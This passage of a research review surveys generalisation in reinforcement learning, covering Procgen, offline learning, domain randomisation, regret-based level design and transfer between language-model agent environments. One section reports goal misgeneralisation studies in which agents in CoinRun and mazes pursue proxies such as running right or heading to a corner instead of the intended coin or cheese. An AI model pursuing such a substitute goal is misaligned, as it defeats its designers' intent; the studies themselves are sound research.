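The most discouraging results come from heist, a maze with keys and locks. Each attempt scores either 0 or 10 points, so average scores convert directly into success rates. On new levels, the trained agents succeeded about 29% of the time and random play about 32%. When the agents always took their most probable action, they succeeded about 5% of the time. The generalisation gap in that test was only 0.7 points, but the agents scored below random play on both the training levels and the new ones.

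Longer training did not help on new levels. After 25 million steps, heist agents averaged 6.9 points on their training levels, compared with 3.5 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.0, compared with 3.2 for random play. Keshari changed other training settings along with the number of steps, and his agents are generally weaker than those in the literature, so his results don't show the best achievable performance. But he points out that heist agents in the original Procgen study scored only about 2 points on new levels, which is also close to chance.

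The selection of test levels can change a study's conclusion. Keshari compared two network designs on the game heist by testing the same trained networks on three random selections of new levels. The p-value for the difference between the designs ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher who used only one selection could have reported either a significant difference or none.

### Learning from recorded play

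All of these agents learned by playing. In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded rollouts and never plays during training. The simplest method is imitation, also called behavioural cloning. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions would have been better than the recorded ones.

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared offline methods with agents that learn by playing. They collected datasets of different sizes and skill levels from Procgen and from WebShop, the simulated online store, which tests agents on new instructions instead of new levels. The offline methods did worse in new environments than the agents that had played. *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version, reports that the offline methods also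 did significantly worse in the training environments, so poor generalisation explains only part of the difference.

Imitation typically did better than offline reinforcement learning, even though it ignores the rewards. One possible reason is that offline reinforcement learning has to estimate the value of actions missing from the recorded data, and the agent can never try those actions to check the estimates. Imitation avoids these estimates, but it seldom does better than the people or agents it copies.

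Mediratta and colleagues found that more varied data improved performance in new environments for every offline method, while simply having more data did not. This agrees with the CoinRun curve, where all agents trained for the same number of steps and only the number of levels differed. A fixed budget for recordings is therefore better spent on many levels than on recording the same ones again.

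How the demonstrators play also affects how well agents do on new levels. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares agents that imitate ordinary experts with agents that imitate "blindfolded" experts, who had to solve the levels without some of the information about the task. The agents were trained on 200 levels each of Procgen's heist and maze games, which the paper describes as the hardest in the suite for generalisation. Both groups scored close to the maximum on training levels. On new levels, the agents that copied ordinary experts got slightly worse with further training, while those that copied blindfolded experts kept improving.

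An expert who can see the whole maze walks straight to the goal, and a network can reproduce such routes by memorising them. A blindfolded expert has to search for the goal, which also works in mazes the agent has never seen. The robot zookeeper of Ghosh and colleagues could likewise either read the map or look through the windows.

### Running past the coin

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a policy that collects the coin and a policy that runs to the right earn the same reward in every level the generator can produce. An agent therefore can't learn from more of these levels which policy its designers wanted, and researchers can't use them to test which one it learned.

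In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, far more levels than needed to close the usual gap between performance on training levels and new ones. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

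Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right did almost as well, getting the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could well explain the 3.6-point difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

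This behaviour could mean that the agent had learned to run to the right or that it had learned to go to the wall, since the coin was next to a wall during training. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and continued to the right.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

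Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three mazes. In the first, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the second, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its training gave no reason to prefer colour over shape. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When it was tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

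Here, "goal" describes only behaviour, not what the network represents internally. The formal definition compares two probabilities of an observed rollout τ. The first, p_agt(τ), assumes the rollout came from a policy that pursues some reward function, and the second, p_dev(τ), assumes it came from a policy that was not optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

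Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid world, using rollouts they constructed themselves. Starting from equal odds, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a rollout came from a goal-directed policy if the agent headed straight for the goal's old position. The probability was 0.07 if the agent wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation is intractable for large environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun depends on watching the agent and on experiments like the permeable wall.

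### Training levels that tell the two goals apart

One remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and less often still when the share was larger. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every training level. Their agent also collected coins in the remaining 80%, where it had never seen one.

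The problem was harder to fix in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged it. Scores on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept favouring the corner until the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs evidently depends on the game, and a designer who doesn't know which shortcut the agent will learn can't easily tell which feature to vary.

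*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. It calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there reduces the agent's reward. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal and fails in all of them lowers the average training return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore end with this policy. If most levels it encounters after training are distinguishing, the policy will fail most of the time.

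Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train for minimax regret over all possible levels. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in any maze where the cheese is far from the corner, however rare such mazes are. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under every mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero.

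Experiments with three simple grid games varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% to succeed in two of the games and 1% in the third. The alternative methods estimate the current policy's regret in each level and train more often on levels where it is high. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all these methods succeeded with a share of 1%, and some with less.

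The methods' success depended on how accurately they estimated regret, which requires knowing the best achievable return in a level. The strongest method, which also made new levels by editing old ones, was robust at every share tested when a separate program computed that return exactly. Such a program rarely exists outside simple games, so the practical substitute is the highest return the agent has obtained in the level. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely got a high return by chance in distinguishing levels. The substitute therefore underestimated the regret there, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary random training.

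No method can prioritize a kind of level that it never encounters. Without any distinguishing levels to start from, the level-editing method succeeded only when its edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in these levels, which a designer can't take for granted in situations nobody anticipated.

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, addressed the case where the agent gets no reward information from levels with a moved coin. Their agent first explored 50 such levels and recorded images of them. A proprietary algorithm compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then chose between two pictures that illustrated the candidates. The agent practised for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins,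 using the chosen function as its reward.

This agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version without the human choice, which pursued the average of the two candidates, got it in 65.42%. Both versions had practised on levels with moved coins, so neither result is strictly zero-shot. Armstrong and colleagues don't report a score for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining coins an agent could have got.

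## Generating training levels by randomisation and by search

CoinRun and Procgen generate each kind of level with a probability set in advance. Developers can also widen the range of a simulator's settings, such as surface friction or wall position, or let a program choose levels that suit the agent's current ability.

### Random settings

Domain randomisation means drawing a simulator's settings at random throughout training. Robotics researchers train in simulators because practice on real machines is slow and can be dangerous, and they randomise the settings because no simulator matches a real room exactly. If the simulated rooms vary enough, the network may respond to the real one as it would to another variation.

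In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on a network that locates an object on a table. The network is one component of a robot, not a policy. Its simulated training pictures had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting, slightly different camera positions and up to ten irrelevant objects. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on real webcam pictures, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. A robot that used the networks for two of the objects picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

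Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Without irrelevant objects in the training pictures, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Adding random noise to the pictures made almost no difference.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure for control policies. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it against the physical robot, so that random variations of the simulator can cover the robot's real behaviour. They then train one policy to maximise average return across the randomised simulators and run it on the robot without further training.

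### Ranges that widen during training

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice for a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. In their method, automatic domain randomisation, each setting starts at a single value, calibrated on the real hand where possible. From time to time, the algorithm fixes one setting at one end of its current range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outward by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and inward if the average is below a lower one.

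By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

The researchers compared ranges set automatically with ranges set by hand on an easier task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 targets, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of targets over 500 simulated trials and 10 trials on the real hand.

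| Training ranges | Training time | Targets in simulation | Targets on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in the run | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, later | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, later still | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, separate large run | Longer, at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated trials used the hand-set ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them. That policy still did far worse on the real hand than the automatic policy with the same training time. By the end of that training, the automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones, measured by the geometric mean of their widths. The other automatic rows are weaker evidence about the effect of width, because the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

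Widening the ranges gradually also speeds up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the policies learned more slowly on wider ranges. They made this comparison only in simulation.

Ordinary software computed the moves for solving the Rubik's cube, and the policy only had to carry them out. The test sequence had 26 face rotations and 17 turns of the whole cube. Using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half the sequence in 6 of 10 trials and all of it in 2. When a camera system had to estimate those angles, the policy reached the halfway point in 2 trials and never finished. A policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves. Training the best policy took about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

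The policy had a memory, which let it adapt within a rollout. In simulation, its first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which took about 4 seconds. Part of that delay came from the cube's random starting position, but turns also slowed down when the researchers erased the memory mid-trial, and then sped up again. Another network, given only the contents of the memory, predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average at chance level at the start and with over 80% accuracy after some handling. The policy thus uses the rollout to find out which environment it is in, as the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues requires.

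### Choosing levels by regret

Drawing settings at random works less well when useful levels require rare combinations of them. Blocks scattered at random over a grid, for example, seldom line up into the long walls of a maze. A program that instead searches for levels where the agent scores lowest can produce impossible levels by walling in the goal.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed choosing levels by regret instead. In unsupervised environment design, the paper's name for the general problem, a developer provides a simulator that has free parameters and an algorithm chooses their values. As in the example of the lamp and the door, the minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest worst-case regret, here over all the levels the simulator can produce.

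One of the paper's examples has two levels and two policies. Suppose the levels are mazes that look the same from the start, and the policies are searching for the goal and standing still. In the open maze, searching leads to a goal worth 100 points. In the sealed maze, the goal is unreachable and searching loses 1 point. Standing still scores 0 in both.

| Policy | Return, open maze | Return, sealed maze | Regret, open maze | Regret, sealed maze |
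|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Search | 100 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A designer who cares only about the lowest possible return would choose standing still, which returns 0, because searching can lose 1 point. Under minimax regret, the designer would choose searching, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for standing still. Under domain randomisation, the choice depends on how often the generator produces open mazes. If their share is s, searching averages 100s − (1 − s) points, which is positive only when s is above 1/101, about 1%.

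The best possible return in a level is rarely known, so PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret with a second agent, called the antagonist. It trains three networks together: a level generator, the antagonist and the protagonist, which is the agent the developer intends to use.

In the maze game, the generator places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several rollouts in the finished maze. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

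Both agents score 0 in a sealed maze, so the generator gets no reward for it. If faster solutions score higher, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist can solve such mazes, the generator has to produce harder ones.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the generator and antagonist in such an equilibrium are also playing their best joint response to the protagonist, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. In games where every rollout clearly succeeds or fails, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax-regret policy also succeeds on every solvable level. But Dennis and colleagues don't prove that training reaches an equilibrium, and training several networks against each other may not converge.

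Training at the equilibrium can also provide little useful practice. In the example with two mazes, a protagonist that can't tell the mazes apart does best by searching with probability 100/101, which gives a regret of about 0.99 in both. At equilibrium, the generator produces the sealed maze 100 times out of 101, so most training would take place in a maze where there is almost nothing left to learn.

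Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on human-designed mazes, with 50 trials per method in each. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a generator that minimised their return and 0% for domain randomisation. In another, Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. On easier tests that only changed the number of blocks, all three methods transferred well, though agents trained against the return-minimising generator did significantly worse in one of them. PAIRED clearly helped with long, structured routes, but its agents still failed in most trials of both Labyrinth and Maze.

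### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's generator has to learn which levels are useful, and it adapts slowly. A simpler approach is to draw levels at random and return to those that seem worth more practice. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) does this by scoring each level by the average size of the critic's errors during the agent's latest rollout there. The critic is the network that estimates future reward.

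When the agent solves a level only some of the time, its returns vary and the critic often predicts them wrongly. The critic's errors are small in a level far beyond the agent's ability, because the critic learns to predict failure, and they should also be small in a level the agent has mastered. Levels with large errors should therefore be those at the limit of the agent's ability.

The algorithm either replays a stored level or draws a new one. To choose which level to replay, it ranks the stored levels by score. In its simplest setting, it gives each one a probability proportional to 1/rank, so with three stored levels the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. It mixes these with a second set of probabilities that favours levels it hasn't used for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

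Jiang and colleagues report that replay significantly improved scores on new levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Combined with a method that alters the images, it raised the test return by over 76% relative to standard training. These test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, unlike the hand-designed mazes used to test PAIRED.

The original replay method lacks a guarantee like PAIRED's, so *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modifies it to obtain one at equilibrium. The modified method updates the agent's weights only after rollouts in replayed levels and uses new random levels only for scoring, as Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues explain in *No Regrets* (2024). It therefore needs twice as many simulator steps for the same number of updates.

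ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also edits the levels it replays. After the agent trains on a high-scoring level, the algorithm makes a small random change to it, such as adding a wall, and has the agent play the new level without training on it. If that level scores high enough, the algorithm stores it for later. Repeated edits can turn a simple room into an arrangement that a random generator would hardly ever produce. If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent again has a minimax-regret policy. ACCEL trains only one agent and runs on a single desktop graphics processor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same kind of editing to counter goal misgeneralisation.

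Rutherford and colleagues compared domain randomisation with several versions of level replay and ACCEL in Minigrid, the grid-world software used for the PAIRED mazes. Most methods performed about equally well on the hand-designed test mazes.

### Whether the scores measure regret

The guarantees apply to true regret, but level replay and ACCEL use substitutes for it. One substitute, positive value loss, averages the critic's errors, counting only those where the outcome was better than predicted. Another, MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has obtained in the level minus the critic's average estimate over the rollout.

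Both can be wrong even in simple cases. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 point. If the agent has never solved a solvable level, its highest return is 0 and the critic predicts 0, so MaxMC gives a score of 0 although the true regret is 1. If the agent always solves a level but the critic wrongly predicts 0.7, the score is 0.3 although the true regret is 0.

To find out how often this happens, Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates using distance readings. They chose equal numbers of levels from ten bands of success rate, ranging from never solved to always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, but for solvable levels it should have fallen, because regret falls as the agent succeeds more often. Positive value loss was noisy and gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford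 and colleagues suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

They propose choosing levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The factor p is the chance of a successful rollout to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. For a solvable level worth 1 point, regret and learnability compare as follows.

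| Success rate p | Regret, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The Sampling For Learnability algorithm chooses levels without a critic. With its default settings, it runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. It then repeats the selection with the updated agent. The extra rollouts take little time in simulators that run thousands of levels in parallel, but could be slow elsewhere.

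Rutherford and colleagues also tested robustness more directly than hand-designed mazes allow. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels and found those where each agent did worst, for example the worst 1%. They then ran each agent again on its worst levels and reported the success rate from this second run, since an agent can do badly on a level once by chance.

In Minigrid and the single-robot version of JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the whole set of levels, but agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels. In JaxNav with several robots, the regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation, and choosing levels for learnability outperformed all of them.

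These results are evidence against the substitutes for regret, not regret itself. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues trained an agent on levels chosen by 1 − p, using only levels they knew to be solvable, where this score is close to true regret. The agent did about as well as one trained on levels chosen by learnability. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the score worked badly because it favoured them.

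Learnability is 0 when p is 0, so selecting levels by learnability excludes unsolvable levels without a separate check. It also excludes solvable levels where the agent always fails. If an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal in a rare kind of level, its regret there is 1 but the level's learnability is 0. The agent would meet such levels only in the random half of its training, at their usual low frequency. The method also requires an environment without randomness, where every outcome is either success or failure. Rutherford and colleagues suggest the variance of the return as a possible replacement for learnability in other settings.

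*TRACED* (2025) still uses regret to choose levels, but adds a term for how badly a network predicts the next state of the level. It also estimates how much practice in one level helps in others. The paper reports better zero-shot results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and its tests with individual components removed suggest that the prediction-error term makes the levels become complex quickly.

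A learned generator like PAIRED's may place dozens of objects before it receives a single reward, so it is hard to work out which placement made the level useful. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give the generator more frequent rewards and use a new estimate of regret. They report that their method consistently beats existing ones, by the widest margin in large environments.

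*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses p(1 − p), citing results from Rutherford and colleagues. But *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still weights levels by positive value loss, so researchers have not settled on a score.

### Larger simulators

Other projects have enlarged the set of possible levels. XLand (2021), a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind, varies the terrain, the objects, the other players and the rules of the game. AdA (2023) uses an extended version of XLand to train agents with memory, which can improve over several attempts at an unfamiliar task. Kinetix (2024) builds two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. All three projects tested their agents on tasks withheld from training, including some hand-designed ones.

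Rutherford and colleagues tried learnability on XLand-Minigrid, an XLand-style grid-world benchmark where the rules also change from task to task. Learnability beat both level replay and domain randomisation when given the same computing time as level replay.

In such a simulator, an agent can meet rules it has never encountered, but these rules still combine elements that the designers programmed, and the agent observes and acts in the same format. PAIRED's generator is more restricted. It can place blocks in any arrangement, including the human-designed Labyrinth, but it can't produce a door that needs a key. The minimax-regret guarantee likewise covers only levels that the simulator can generate.

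Among these tests, only the robot hand had to work outside its simulator. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a pen. The policy had not trained for any of these conditions but could still make several moves under each, although the researchers did not measure how much worse it performed. The task was still the one from the simulator, with the same kind of hand, commands and goals.

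## Training language-model agents in one environment and testing in others

Because a language model writes all its actions as text, researchers can measure how well it transfers between environments with different rules and commands. They train one copy of a model in each environment and test every copy in all of them. The scores form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. The diagonal cells show how each copy performs in the environment it was trained in, usually on new tasks. For every other cell, the transfer gain is the copy's score minus the starting model's score in the same test environment.

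A matrix of training and test environments shows which training environments help or harm a given model in other environments. It doesn't show why, because any two environments differ in many ways. Each row requires a full training run, so the matrices are small.

Two studies from early 2026 trained language-model agents in one environment and tested them in others, using seven environments between them. Xi and colleagues found that training usually raised scores in the other environments, though only slightly, while Liu and colleagues found that it usually lowered them.

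| Environment | What the agent does | Study |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Searches an online store and buys a product that fits a description | Both |
| ALFWorld | Finds, heats, cleans and moves objects in a household | Both |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with the help of a search engine | Xi and colleagues |
| TextCraft | Crafts items in a text game based on Minecraft | Xi and colleagues |
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball" in a grid world | Xi and colleagues |
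| SciWorld | Does laboratory experiments, such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity | Liu and colleagues |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target in a grid, without getting it stuck in a corner | Liu and colleagues |

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Both studies trained their agents with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a critic. It has the agent attempt the same task several times, eight in both studies, and compares the attempts with each other. If rollout i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

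Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of the eight rollouts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The algorithm then makes every action in the successful rollouts more probable and every action in the failed ones less probable, regardless of which action decided the result.

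Two terms keep the policy from changing too fast. Let ρ be an action's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the agent played the rollout. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so moving an action's probability further in the favoured direction does not increase the objective. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the starting model. The constant β sets the weight of this penalty.

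If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, each earns the mean reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Rutherford and colleagues use this variance as a learnability score to choose levels. GRPO therefore makes little progress with a model that almost never succeeds, and this affected how Liu and colleagues set up their study.

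### Small average gains with Qwen models

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight rollouts per test task and rounded to one decimal place. WebShop and BabyAI award partial credit, so their scores aren't strictly success rates.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
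|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The 7B agents gained between 15 and 65 points in the environments they were trained in. In other environments, they gained an average of 3.44 points, and the 3B agents gained 3.32. Agents transferred far better to harder tasks within the same environment. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones by 60.1 points.

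Gains varied widely between test environments. All four agents trained elsewhere improved in BabyAI, by 10.6 points on average. Excluding BabyAI lowers the 7B agents' average gain from 3.44 to about 1.7 points. In ALFWorld and SearchQA, scores fell slightly on average. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checking of commands and sparse feedback. In ALFWorld, for example, every invalid command returns "Nothing happens." But they classify TextCraft as equally strict, with equally sparse rewards, and every agent trained elsewhere improved there.

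Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. TextCraft has 100 test tasks, so at a success rate of about one third, the standard error of a score is between 1.7 and 4.7 points, depending on how similar the eight rollouts of each task are.

The largest positive transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the 7B model gained 18.48 points and the 3B model 7.67. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product. This suggests that the two tasks share a skill, though WebShop training raised the 7B model's SearchQA score by only 2.09 points. SearchQA requires an agent to refine its query when the first answer is wrong, which learning to search for products may not teach.

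The largest loss came from training the 7B model in BabyAI, which lowered its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and could not produce valid actions without it. Their other results cast doubt on this as a full explanation. The same agent scored 5.62 points higher than the starting model in TextCraft and 1.57 points higher in ALFWorld, and neither environment provides a list. The 3B model also trained with the list, but its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

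The first version of the study describes transfer to unseen environments as "weaker" than transfer across difficulty levels. The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable" instead, which fits the matrix better.

Training in one environment may help little in another, even when the two seem closely related. *State2State* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on SciWorld tasks had limited benefits in ALFWorld, although in both environments the agent handles objects through text commands. Agents trained for the same number of steps with the paper's own method, which first explores SciWorld to collect states for the agent to reach, did better in ALFWorld.

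### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B agents in a second environment after the first, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The agents forgot little, with scores in the first environment falling by an average of 2.0 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.88 to 71.63 after training in SearchQA.

Agents trained in one environment and then a second did not generally reach higher final scores in the second than agents trained only there. They did better in only 5 of the 20 pairs of environments, and on average scored 2.3 points lower. For example, an agent trained in ALFWorld and then in BabyAI scored 75.59 in BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for one trained only in BabyAI. The paper's claim that agents trained in both environments match or exceed those trained only in the second is therefore stronger than its table of final scores supports.

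The order of training also affected an agent's scores in environments it had not trained in. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA beat those trained in the opposite order by 15.63 points in TextCraft and 10.00 in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that the easier environment, in this case BabyAI, should come first. In WebShop, however, the agent that started with SearchQA scored higher, with 44.36 against 33.71.

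Finally, they compared training in all five environments one after another with training on a random mixture of their tasks. Both gave similar final scores, and the order of the environments made little difference, though the researchers tried only a few of the 120 possible orders. Mixing is therefore a practical way to train one agent to handle all five. The comparison doesn't test generalisation to unseen environments, because the agent was trained in every environment it was tested in. Studies that train on many synthetic environments can keep some back to test this.

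### Losses with a Llama model

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its success rate was near zero in WebShop and SciWorld, so they couldn't have measured a decline there. They therefore prepared two starting models:

- The WebShop start had already had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%.
- The warm-up start had imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of a model's own rollouts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

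They then trained copies of each for 150 steps in one environment. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the last four saved versions of each agent and three repetitions of the experiment.

| Starting model | Then trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop start | (no further training) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
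| | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| Warm-up start | (no further training) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Of the 18 scores outside the training environment, 16 are lower than before training. The two exceptions are small gains in Sokoban.

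Part of this decline is forgetting. The starting model trained in WebShop had gained nearly all its ability there from 20 steps of practice, and further training in ALFWorld or Sokoban removed more than half of that ability. Its remaining score of about 15% was still higher than the original Llama's, so calling WebShop an "unseen" environment here is misleading. The two drops in WebShop make up about two thirds of the total decline from this starting model.

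Forgetting recent training can't explain the other declines. The WebShop start had no training in ALFWorld, yet further WebShop training cut its success rate there from 25.8% to 10.8%. The warm-up data did not include Sokoban, but all three agents trained in other environments from the warm-up start got worse at it.

### Which training environments do the least harm

Liu and colleagues ranked the agents in each test environment, added up each agent's ranks, and looked for properties of the training environments that matched the totals. One was state richness, the amount of information in an observation, measured by its length in characters. Another was planning complexity, the difficulty of composing a long plan, measured by the average length of 128 rollouts from the warm-up start. Failed rollouts count as 50 steps, the maximum.

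| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average rollout length | Success rate of the warm-up start | Sum of ranks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0% | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1% | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3% | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9% | 8 |

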